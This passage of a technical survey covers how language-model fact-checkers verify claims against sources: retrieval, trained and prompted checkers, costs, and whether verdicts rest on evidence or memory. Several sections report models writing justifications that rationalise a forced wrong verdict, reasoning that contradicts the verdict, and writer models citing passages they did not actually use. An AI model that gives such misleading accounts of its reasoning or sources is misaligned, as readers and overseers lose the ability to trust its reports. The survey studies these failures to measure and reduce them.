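| Picked by annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Surprisingly, the model did worse with retrieved evidence than with none. Without evidence, it presumably answered from memory or from cues in the wording of the claim. With evidence, the model was prompted to judge by the passages, so "not enough information" was the right answer when they didn't settle the claim. The benchmark still counts that answer as an error, because the annotators had better evidence. So the 38.1% shows that the search was poor, but it may not be a good measure of how well the model read what it was given. The 87.3% also needs some caution, because the hand-picked evidence for AVeriTeC again consists of the annotators'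 answers.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that curated evidence made an even larger difference in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They asked 15 models to reproduce the ratings of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that grades political claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The main comparison covers 6,137 claims. Given only the claim and the name of the person who made it, standard models reached a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models did little better, and web search helped only moderately, although PolitiFact's articles are online.

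The researchers then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave the models the three, six or nine most similar to each claim. The best result was 0.90, from GPT-4o with nine summaries. But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well by finding the right article and copying its rating, without weighing any evidence. I think the result is encouraging for matching new claims to existing fact-checks, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a model can work out a verdict from raw sources.

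These experiments disagree less than they seem to about where errors come from. When the evidence is easy to find, most errors happen after the search. In a large or badly matched collection, the search becomes a serious problem too. Accuracy alone doesn't show which step failed, so *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test of question answering on very long documents, also records whether a system reached the right pages. A better search won't fix wrong answers from a system that had already reached them.

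### Definitions and exceptions elsewhere in the document

An excerpt can be relevant, accurately quoted and still misleading. Suppose clause 4 of a lease allows tenants to keep pets, and clause 31 excludes dogs. A checker given only clause 4 will accept the claim that tenants may keep a dog. Clause 4 supports that claim on its own, and only the full lease shows that the verdict is wrong.

Definitions cause the same trouble and are harder to notice. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution agreement that requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks". Elsewhere, the contract defines "Trademarks" as only the names in Exhibit A, so the distributor does not have to report a confusingly similar name that isn't listed there, although the clause alone suggests it does. GPT-5.6 Terra got this right only when it had the definition.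 When Wu and Xiao ran ordinary searches on a collection of commercial contracts, the searches retrieved the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

They tested the effect with multiple-choice questions rather than claims, but a checker faces the same problem. In one set, they invented the vocabulary of a trading desk and a restaurant group, so they knew which common words had new meanings. Without the definitions, GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of the questions about redefined words wrong, compared with 4.2% for words used in their usual sense. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller model, got 44.2% and 14.8% wrong.

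Inconsistent answers and low stated confidence, the usual warning signs of error, were little help. When Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek the same questions ten more times, it repeated 41% of its original errors identically every time. On redefined words, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. This makes sense because the passage contains no sign that a familiar word has an unfamiliar meaning.

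Supplying the definition from the source raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the invented vocabulary from 70% to 97%. A definition the model wrote from its own knowledge raised it only to 71%. Results on real contracts were mixed. On 1,500 contract questions, the source definitions fixed 163 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 320 errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Some definitions point to another part of the contract, such as an exhibit, and some of the questions were faulty. Models had drafted the questions and answers. One of the researchers reviewed 27 of them, mostly chosen because two models disagreed about the answer, and found 14 invalid or impossible to answer from the source.

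A search can at least fetch definitions automatically. In a further test on 1,200 contract questions, adding the definition of every defined term the program detected raised accuracy from 82.1% to 88.2%. Adding definitions would catch the "Trademarks" problem but not the exclusion of dogs in clause 31, because "pets" might not be a defined term.

### Reading the whole document instead

Many checkers cannot avoid the search by reading the whole source document, because it can be too long for them. According to *Fast and Faithful* (2026), most checkers in use are small classifiers that read about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. They check a claim against the start of a long document, or a few passages from it, and can miss a deciding clause elsewhere.

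Large models can read far more, but extra text tends to make them less accurate. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) tested this in fact-checking by varying the total length from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens while always including the right evidence. Average accuracy was typically lower at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000, though two Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and then partly recovered.

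Most evidence on much longer documents comes from question answering. In *VELD-QA* (2026), an open model called MUSE Glimmer 30B answered 73.9% of questions correctly when given only the pages with the evidence, and 53.2% when given every page. One retrieval model searching long documents placed 85.2% of the evidence pages in its top three results when the evidence was on a single page, but only 70.0% when it was spread over two or more.

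The format of a document can matter as much as its length. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet the same documents as raw PDF files and as extracted text. With PDFs, accuracy fell from 57% on documents of 50 to 75 pages to 15% on those of 125 to 150 pages, though incomplete requests may explain part of the drop. With extracted text, accuracy fell only from 59% to 55%. If a checker makes errors on long PDFs, it is probably worth converting the files to text before blaming their length.

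A checker can also be given an amount of text between a few short passages and the whole document. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for long AI-written reports, splits each source into chunks of about 1,000 tokens and checks a claim against the most relevant ones. In one setup, using four chunks instead of two raised accuracy from 77.0% to 79.3% and the cost of checking 1,000 claims from $0.95 to $1.28. *DEER* uses two chunks because it has a very large number of claims to check. For a single contract, the extra 33 cents per 1,000 claims would be easy to justify.

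## How a model reaches its verdict

Given the claim and the passages, a checker can reach its verdict in two ways. A small model trained for this one task reads both and outputs a score, which a program turns into "supported" or "unsupported". A general-purpose language model gets instructions in ordinary language, may write out some reasoning, and then states a verdict.

### Trained checkers

The first trained checkers were entailment models, which estimate how likely it is that one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Most were trained on pairs of texts that were each only a sentence or two long, so they performed poorly on whole articles. SummaC (Laban et al., 2022) therefore scored each sentence of a summary against every sentence of the article, kept the highest score for each summary sentence, and averaged those scores. This method fails when a fact follows only from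 two article sentences together, because neither scores highly alone. AlignScore (2023) compared claims with longer chunks of text and was trained on 4.7 million examples.

*MiniCheck* reports how these checkers did on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled claims from existing datasets. The better version of SummaC reached 67.9% balanced accuracy and AlignScore 70.4%. One entailment model about 30 times the size of AlignScore reached only 61.0%.

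MiniCheck attributes the problem to training data that had few claims with several facts and few facts that depended on several sentences. It uses GPT-4 to write better examples. The first method starts with a claim and generates documents to go with it. An invented example of such a claim is that Harrow tested Zelorin on 60 adults and published the results in 2024.

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into two facts, the 60 adults and the publication date.
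2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination. For the first fact, these might be "The trial enrolled 30 adults in Leeds" and "It enrolled another 30 in York, the only other site."
3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all four sentences but doesn't state the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document without one of the sentences, such as the one about York. This document no longer shows that there were 60 adults, so it should not support the claim. The developers keep it only if GPT-4 confirms that the remaining sentence and the other facts don't establish the missing fact.
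5. The facts are recombined into every possible shorter claim, each with its own label. The document without York still supports the claim about 2024, but not the claim about 60 adults.

A claim with n facts yields 2ⁿ − 1 claims in the last step, including the full claim. A document that lacks support for one fact fails to support 2ⁿ⁻¹ of these claims, or four out of seven when n is three. The same claim therefore appears with both labels, so the model cannot learn to guess the verdict from the claim's wording alone.

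The second method starts from real documents, which are closer to what a checker will be used on. The developers cut each document into three chunks and had GPT-4 summarise each chunk in a sentence. They assumed these summaries were correct, because models rarely make mistakes on such short texts. Then they deleted the sentences of a chunk one at a time and checked which facts in the summary still had support. They also compared each summary with the other two chunks, which might support some of the same facts in different words.

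The two methods produced about 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. The best resulting model, MiniCheck-FT5, has 770 million parameters. Small changes to the usual threshold of 0.5 have hardly any effect, because most checkers give scores close to 0 or 1.

In 2024, this small model reached 74.7% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, against 75.3% for GPT-4 and 74.1% for Claude 3 Opus. Running roughly 13,000 checks cost $0.24 with the small model, $107 with GPT-4 and $165 with Claude. The $0.24 covers only computing time, at 80 cents an hour for a graphics processor, and not the cost of producing the training data, much of which GPT-4 wrote.

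### Prompted checkers

GPT-4's prompt in that comparison contained only an instruction. Seo and colleagues tested prompts that also contained worked examples. They gave 12 general models the same nine examples, three for each of the usual verdicts. All but one model scored higher on their ClearFacts test set. The best, OpenAI's o1, rose from a macro F1 of 85.4 to 88.7, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 67.2 to 73.9. The choice of examples made little difference, since GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets. Seo and colleagues suspect that examples help because a short instruction can't cover all the borderline cases. But examples can also lower scores, as they did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lost about eight points on the scientific claims.

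A newer MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters scored 81.2 on the same test. On claims from LLM-AggreFact, it was only three or four points behind o1 with examples. The gap was 10 or 11 points on Hover, where a claim combines facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 16 to 19 points on CoverBench, which includes tables and other complex formats. (The ranges reflect small differences between two sets of figures in the paper.)

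Better training data closed part of this gap. To create a claim that takes several steps to check, Seo and colleagues had a model take a fact from one article, such as that computers can execute programs. The model then asked a related question, such as what a program is, and answered it from another article. The claim combined both facts, so removing either article produced an unsupported example. Adding 25,200 examples of this kind to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model raised its score from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench. The resulting checker, ClearCheck, scored 83.8 overall, better than MiniCheck but well below o1.

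The wording of the instructions can matter even more than examples. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave models 84 false claims that cite real studies but misrepresent them. Given the full study and a short prompt, GPT-5 correctly labelled 32.5% of the claims as incorrect. A more detailed prompt raised this to 74.6%. With that prompt, Qwen3-32B reached 73.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 44.6%. But because all the claims were false, a prompt that just made a model more likely to label any claim as incorrect would also have raised its score. The test would need some true claims to rule that out.

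### What written reasoning adds

ClearCheck can give its verdict directly or write out its reasoning first. It scores 83.8 either way, but the written reasoning can help a person see where a check went wrong.

In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) report a much larger benefit. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 24,100 examples of reasoning by GPT-4o-mini, keeping only those that ended in the correct verdict. It reached 78.1% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, while a version trained to give only the verdict reached 57.5%.

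That gap probably exaggerates the value of reasoning, because the verdict-only version's scores were suspiciously low. On SciFact it scored 21.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. MiniCheck-FT5 is smaller and doesn't reason either, but it scored 74.7% on an earlier version of LLM-AggreFact. The comparison with the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on SciFact is also doubtful. Rao and colleagues report a score of exactly 50.0% for it, which is what a model would get by giving every claim the same verdict, whereas Seo and colleagues measured a macro F1 of about 90 on claims from the same dataset.

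Models of this size also seem to need training before reasoning helps them. When Rao and colleagues asked the untrained base model to reason step by step, its score fell from 55.7% to 51.4%. The trained model was most accurate with medium-length reasoning. With short reasoning, it tended to accept claims that merely shared words with the source, and with very long reasoning, it rejected too many supported claims. Harder claims may lead to longer reasoning, so the length itself may not cause the errors.

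*Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) reports that when reasoning models look for misinformation, they go through more verification steps and tend to call an item fake if any one step finds a fault. Each extra step adds another chance of a false alarm, as each extra fact does when a checker splits a sentence into separate facts.

### When the reasoning and the verdict disagree

Most language models write from left to right. If such a model gives its verdict first, the explanation that follows cannot have influenced it. Reasoning written before the verdict can influence it, but may not.

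In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) studied how a model reaches its verdict using LLaDA-8B, which, unlike most language models, can fill in the words of its answer in any order. Even when the prompt asked for the justification first, LLaDA settled on a verdict within its first few steps and wrote most of the justification afterwards. Devasier then fixed the verdict to the wrong answer and let the model write the rest. In 44% of cases, the justification supported the right verdict instead. In the other 56%, it supported the wrong one with faulty logic, invented facts or other errors.

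Justifications can still change a verdict if the model is given them first. LLaDA was right 97.1% of the time when given justifications written by people, but only 57.3% of the time when given those it had written to support wrong verdicts it was forced to give. In one example, the evidence confirmed that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court but gave no date. The justification included a made-up September date, which the model used to reject a claim with the correct October date. Making LLaDA write most of its justification before choosing a verdict lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 71.9%. These justifications were limited to about 48 tokens, which may have left too little room for useful reasoning.

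The order made less difference for ordinary models. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 69.7% to 72.5% when it gave its reasons first, while Qwen3-8B fell from 89.5% to 88.0%. Qwen had a separate thinking mode on, so it could reason before its visible answer in either order.

Some models may write reasoning that they barely use. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested which written steps a model needed to reach its answer. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks. The tasks included judging sentiment and solving maths problems but not checking claims against sources, where the figures could be quite different.

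A model's verdict can also contradict its own reasoning. In the Labor Day example, the model reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong verdict. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which GPT-5-mini rejected a correct assessment in its written reasoning and then marked the assessment as correct. A test that scores only verdicts would count this as a success. The study did not measure how often such contradictions occur.

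Convincing reasoning is not a reliable sign of a correct verdict either. While cleaning their test data, Seo and colleagues found 68 cases where a model's verdict was clearly wrong even though another model had approved its reasoning in three separate checks. In nearly half of these cases, the first model had missed a small detail of the claim.

A model may reach a correct verdict for different reasons than an expert. In the test of 84 false claims, GPT-5's reasoning matched the expert's for 32.1%, Qwen3-32B's for 15.5% and Claude Opus 4.7's for 8.3%. The standard for a match was strict, requiring the same type of fallacy and wording that was similar in substance. Ghafoor and colleagues accepted 81.6% of GPT-5's separate lines of reasoning as either matching the expert's or otherwise valid. GPT-5 was one of the three models that helped judge this, so the figure may be too high.

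### Checkers that return evidence and a correction

A quoted source sentence is easier to verify than a paragraph of reasoning. Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, trained checkers that return, for each sentence of a text, the relevant source sentences and the type of error, if any, with an explanation and a correction.

To make the training data, Bai and colleagues had models write summaries that the source supports and find the evidence for each sentence. A model then inserted an error, for instance by swapping two names, reversing cause and effect, or turning a forecast of growth into actual growth. The original sentence could then serve as the correction. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on 15,660 examples to produce two versions of InFi-Checker.

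| Model | Error types, planted errors (balanced accuracy) | Human-labelled FRANK summaries (balanced accuracy) | Six pass-or-fail tests (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InFi-Checker (Qwen) | 92.3% | 77.2% | 83.7 |
| GPT-5 | 49.1% | 76.5% | 85.9 |
| o3 | 58.0% | 75.5% | 84.8 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 74.4% | 78.0 |

InFi-Checker's large lead in the first column is on a test made in the same way as its training data. On FRANK, where people labelled errors in model-written summaries, it was less than a point ahead of GPT-5. GPT-5 did better on the six pass-or-fail tests, where MiniCheck averaged 81.4. The general models also had to sort errors into categories they had not been trained on, but this doesn't fully explain GPT-5's errors, since it correctly recognised only 41% of the error-free summaries in the first test.

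The explanations seemed to help InFi-Checker find errors. When Bai and colleagues trained the Llama version without explanations and corrections, its score on planted errors fell from 90.9% to 75.0%. They also had Gemini 3 Pro review the answers in which a checker had identified the right error type and sentence. Gemini found faults in fewer than 5% of the quoted evidence and fewer than 2% of the corrections.

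The extra output costs money. Checking 519 summaries cost $4.40 with InFi-Checker's Qwen version, $12.40 with o3 and $23.90 with GPT-5. The Qwen version's cost works out to about $8.50 per thousand summaries, while MiniCheck-FT5 cost about two cents per thousand claims. These two prices are not directly comparable because the summaries were longer than MiniCheck's claims. Still, running a cheap check first, then a detailed one only on the text it rejects, would probably cost less than explaining every verdict.

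### Current models and their costs

In 2026, several companies released *decision models*, which answer a question with a choice from a fixed list and a probability for it, without writing any text. They work much like the older trained checkers but can handle many kinds of question. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that they held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard on 15 November 2026. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max led with 79.5%, followed by Cloudflare's Clef (79.0%), Perplexity's Decider v1.2 and TypeSafe's Jev 1.13.0 (both 78.7%), and Liquid AI's d1-ultra (78.5%).

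Progress on this benchmark has been slow. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had already reached 77.4%. On ExpertQA, one of the datasets in the collection, GPT-4 scored 59.2% in 2024 and nimble-v4-max scored 60.4% in 2026. Disputed labels may partly explain the slow progress.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive general model, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Both researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which builds AI systems. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the counts they report.

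| | Jev 1.13.0 | GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over datasets | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 23.2% | 14.1% |
| Supported claims rejected | 18.2% | 26.6% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |

The models are about equally accurate, though with so few claims the true difference could be several points either way. They differ more clearly in their errors, with Jev letting through more unsupported claims and Astra rejecting more supported ones. Someone who wants to catch as many errors as possible might reasonably pay 187 times as much for Astra, but would have more false alarms to sort through.

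Raising Astra's reasoning effort increased its score only to 74.1% and its cost to $10.70. This is weak evidence about the value of long reasoning, because half of Astra's answers at the higher setting used 21 or fewer tokens of hidden reasoning, and it was instructed not to write any reasoning in its answers.

Hobbs and Hinson found a similar contrast on a sample of 2,992 claims. They tested two commercial decision models and a general frontier model, all unnamed. The decision models passed about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones, while the general model was right on about 80% of each. GauntletScore, which they sell, combines all three and counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. It passed 82.5% of the supported claims and caught 77.5% of the unsupported ones. It scored 79.5% on the full benchmark, level with nimble-v4-max.

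GauntletScore gained most on long news articles with summaries of several sentences. It caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries there, often because it checked each sentence separately, while one of the decision models alone caught 21. A simple rule that compared numbers in the claim and the source was less successful, rejecting 107 supported claims while catching 29 unsupported ones.

More expensive general models don't reliably give better verdicts. Leung and colleagues had eight general models judge whether citations supported the claims attached to them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 score, 0.750, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B the lowest, 0.649, but the margins of error for all eight overlapped. On the easier question of whether a source was relevant, the small GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 0.908. A strong model's overall score can also be misleading. In tests by Usmanova and colleagues,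 Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.3% on AVeriTeC with hand-picked evidence, but its macro F1 was only 71.2, so it must have done much worse on some verdicts than on others.

When a decision model gives a probability with each verdict, its user can reduce some errors by keeping only the highest-confidence verdicts. When Do Rosario and Atef kept the top 56% of Jev's verdicts by confidence, the share of unsupported claims accepted fell from 23.2% to 10.7%. When they kept the top 35%, it fell to 2.1%. The remaining claims must then be checked another way. Astra's verdicts cannot be filtered like this because its programming interface does not provide token probabilities.

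These probabilities are not fully reliable. Of the claims that Jev gave about a 5% chance of being supported, 29% were supported. A randomly chosen correct verdict from Jev has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

This limits the savings from sending only doubtful claims to a stronger model. Do Rosario and Atef simulated a system that kept Jev's confident verdicts and passed the rest to Astra. It reached 74.1% balanced accuracy at $2.92 per thousand claims, about a third of the cost of using Astra for every claim. But sending Astra the same share of claims, chosen at random, worked about as well and cost $2.81. The combined system also accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims, more than Astra did alone.

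## Verdicts that come from the model's memory

A checker can give the right verdict from memory, without using the source. Most language models have memorized that Queen formed in London, so they can answer "supported" whatever document comes with the claim. On a test of well-known facts, such answers look the same as careful checking.

A model that relies on memory may give the wrong verdict when the source disagrees with what it memorised. A model trained before an election may reject a correct claim about who won, even though the source names the winner. A model may also reject an accurate summary of a trial whose result goes against common belief. If the source is silent on the point, the right verdict is "not enough information", but a model that learned the fact in training may still mark the claim as supported.

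Models can score well on common tests without any evidence, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on AVeriTeC. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 out of 100 on nine sets of claims without evidence. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, every model beat chance when given only the claim, and adding the right evidence raised accuracy by at most 20 points.

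The wording of a claim can also give its label away, so not all of this is memory. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciClaimEval* that many test sets create false claims by inserting words such as "not". To see how much depends on recognising the subject, Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, replaced the names in 2,554 AVeriTeC claims with placeholders and gave Qwen3-14B no evidence. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims that the model correctly judged true fell from 42.1% to 13.1%. The second drop barely shows in overall accuracy because about two-thirds of the claims were false. Names clearly matter, but the drop probably overstates the role of memory, because placeholders can make a claim almost meaningless, such as one that some place has developed a vaccine against some person.

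Lu and Setiawan also describe how Facebook removed posts saying that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, then allowed them again in May 2021. A model tested on such a claim today may have been trained on text about later developments in the debate, which a fact-checker in 2020 could not have known about.

### Removing the evidence the model cited

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, test whether a verdict depends on the evidence given for it. Their method, Fact-Ablated Evaluation, works as follows:

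1. The model receives a claim and a set of sentences. It returns a verdict and the sentences that justify it.
2. A program deletes those sentences and asks about the same claim again.
3. The program repeats this until it has made four rounds of deletions.

Once the evidence is gone, the model should change its verdict to "not enough information". In the paper's example, a Llama model kept its "supported" verdict on a claim and cited a different sentence that did not justify the verdict.

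The main measure is *Immediate Sensitivity*. If a₀ is the accuracy before any deletion and a₁ the accuracy after the first, then

Immediate Sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀

Accuracy is always measured against the claim's original label, so a good checker's accuracy should fall close to zero after the first deletion, and its sensitivity should be close to 100%. Llama-3.1-8B starts at 83.08% accuracy on FEVER and has a sensitivity of 43.79%. After the first deletion, it therefore still gives the original label on 83.08% × (1 − 0.4379), or about 46.7%, of claims.

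Two other measures cover the later rounds. *End-State Retention* is 1 − a₄/a₀. Despite its name, it is high when the model has stopped giving the original labels. *Ideal Offset* is 1 minus the average of a₁ to a₄. The last two columns below are calculated from the published measures.

| Model, tested on FEVER | Accuracy with all sentences | Immediate Sensitivity | Accuracy after one deletion | Accuracy after four |
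|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 43.8% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 54.9% | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2% | 67.0% | 27.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75.2% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 10.8% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with REAL | 95.7% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The last two rows compare two ways of training the same model. Ordinary fine-tuning on claims with their evidence made it both the most accurate and the least sensitive model in the table. Deng and colleagues' method, REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), gave almost the same accuracy with nearly perfect sensitivity.

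REAL shows the model each claim twice. With the full text, the model has to produce the correct verdict and the evidence. With the evidence deleted, it has to answer "not enough information" and cite nothing. Training minimises the sum of the two errors:

loss = −log P(correct verdict and evidence | claim, full text) − log P("not enough information", no evidence | claim, text without the evidence)

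This only works if the deletion removes all the evidence. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to settle a claim, but not necessarily every sentence that could settle it. Deng and colleagues therefore had three models search for more evidence and added the sentences that at least two of them chose.

Although the training used only FEVER, sensitivity was also between 92% and 96% on three other datasets, about science, the climate and COVID-19. REAL also raised a small Qwen model's sensitivity on FEVER from 60.0% to 99.0%.

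### Memory or leftover evidence?

Deng and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the untrained models rely more on memory than on the evidence, because the sentences left after a deletion may still support the claim being checked. The program deletes only the sentences the model cited, and Llama cited 69.4% of the annotated evidence sentences. The other 30.6% remained after the first deletion, along with any useful sentences the annotators had not marked.

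The later rounds help separate the two explanations. Deleting sentences does not affect a model's memory, so answers from memory should tend to survive. But Gemini's accuracy fell from 20% to 1%, and the larger Qwen model's fell from 27% to 4%. These two models were probably finding other evidence in the first round, although they may also have become less willing to answer from memory as the text got shorter. Llama's accuracy was still 27% after four deletions and GPT-4o-mini's was 19%, which is better evidence that they were answering from memory.

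Ordinary fine-tuning gave the model no practice at abstaining, which may be the main reason for its low sensitivity. The researchers left out claims labelled "not enough information" because these came without documents, so the model saw only "supported" and "refuted" as correct answers. Still, guessing between two labels would be right about half the time, and this model was right on 86% of claims after the deletions. It must have used memory, leftover evidence or the wording of the claims, but the test does not show which.

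REAL has the opposite advantage because its training closely resembles the test. That training may also make a model abstain too readily. The REAL model cited about 86% of the annotated evidence sentences, so some claims presumably still had usable evidence after the first deletion, yet it gave the correct label on fewer than 1% of claims. On Climate-FEVER, it started at 74.9% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. The ordinarily fine-tuned model may have taken some of its additional correct verdicts from memory. Finding out would require test claims for which "not enough information" is the right answer from the start.

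Deng and colleagues also examined Llama's internal state as they deleted evidence. On three of the four datasets, it moved towards the state the model has when it gets only the claim and an instruction to use general knowledge. They interpret this as a shift towards memory. But deleting sentences also makes the input more like a claim with no evidence, so some movement would be likely even if the model relied no more on memory.

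### Sources that contradict what the model knows

A more direct test is to give the model a source that contradicts its memory. Tests of this kind suggest that some newer models do much better than those in the deletion experiment, which were all small or old.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to grade answers against a reference answer. They then replaced the reference with a wrong one and had the models grade the same answers again. A model that follows the reference should now pass answers that match the wrong reference and reject the others. The table shows the results for science questions with a randomly chosen wrong reference.

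| Grading model | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The losses were especially large when the model had to accept an answer that matched the wrong reference. Rejecting such an answer is equivalent to raising a false alarm in a document check. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with an answer that matched the model's memory, the loss almost disappeared, which suggests that the models could do the task and that the conflict with memory caused the errors.

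Stronger instructions in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. The thinking version of Qwen did far better than the ordinary one, which again suggests that reasoning helps mainly when a model has been trained for it. However, these models graded short answers, and a document usually gives more context than a reference answer.

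*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested newer models on 450 factual questions, each paired with a one-sentence document containing a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the document 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. In a smaller test of 100 questions, all five models in the study were told to use only the document, and they followed it 100% of the time.

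The models followed the document less often when they had already answered from memory earlier in the conversation, with Claude following it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. GPT-5.5 followed it for 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects but only 71.0% of those about famous ones. If a checker behaves the same way, asking for its opinion of a claim before showing it the source could make the check worse.

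In *Task Matters*, however, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that GPT-5.2, when told to answer from a passage alone, scored about 31 points lower if the passage contradicted the model's memory in an implausible way than if it agreed. One of their implausible statements is that a dance party made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. Jeripity Venkata used changes that are easier to believe, mostly replacing one name with another of the same kind, such as one film director with another. Lee and colleagues also found that GPT-4o lost far fewer points with plausible wrong references (22.0 on the science questions) than with random ones. Ordinary corrections and updates may therefore cause current models little trouble, but a source with a very surprising finding could still lead to a wrong verdict.

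It is less clear whether sources newer than a model's training are a special risk. Lee and colleagues found smaller losses in grading accuracy on facts that change quickly, perhaps because models store them less firmly. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) suggests a greater risk, because supplied text shifted models' answers least on facts that change over time or are disputed. These results may not conflict, since Lee and colleagues measured the accuracy of grades rather than how far a text shifts a model's answer.

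A model can also err by judging a claim contradicted when the source doesn't address it. The checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) therefore allows "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim, and gives three worked examples. According to the paper, a judge without this rule mistakes facts missing from the evidence for false ones.

### Changing the evidence but not the claim

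Ho and colleagues designed a test that a model cannot pass from memory alone. They took claims from published papers and altered the table or figure behind each one, for example by changing the numbers in a table so that the claim no longer held. Most claims appear twice, once with the original evidence that supports them and once with the altered version. A model that ignores the evidence gives the same verdict both times, so it gets at most one right.

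*SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 352 such pairs. Claude Fable 5 got both verdicts right for 74.4% of the pairs and GPT-5.5 for 69.9%, although their macro F1 scores on single verdicts were 86.3 and 84.5. A combination of three models gave both versions the same verdict in 96 pairs, choosing "supported" in 65 and "refuted" in 31. Relying on memory would produce this lean towards "supported", but so would missing a small change in a table or chart.

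Some of the labels were also wrong. In one pair, the only edit made a result more statistically significant, so the claim still held. Bao and colleagues consider most of the remaining errors undetectable, because a chart with two swapped legend entries is still consistent with itself. That seems too generous to the models, because a checker only has to notice that the chart as labelled no longer supports the claim, not that someone altered it.

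Much higher scores on this test come from an easier task, in which systems compare two versions of the evidence. The best systems got 98.1% of pairs right this way, according to the *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (2026). A checker in ordinary use has only one version, and the overview lists checking a single claim against its evidence as an open problem.

### When the writer model answers from memory

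Writer models can also answer from memory and then cite a passage they did not use. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, detected this by changing a fact, typically a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. If the answer kept the original fact, it came from memory. This happened for 1.2% of the testable claims from the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 15.7% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. Among the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation.

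If the passages are unaltered, a model that answers from memory may cite one that fully supports its claim. "Supported" is the correct verdict, but it doesn't show that the writer model used the source. Abbas and colleagues found that an entailment model was no better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from answers based on the passages. They attribute this to the method, because a model answering from memory tends to cite a passage that agrees with its answer. But in their test the edited passages no longer contained the date in the answer, so a good checker should have rejected many of these claims. The entailment model probably did poorly partly because it didn't read the dates properly.

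## Unsupported claims that pass: overstatement and misattribution

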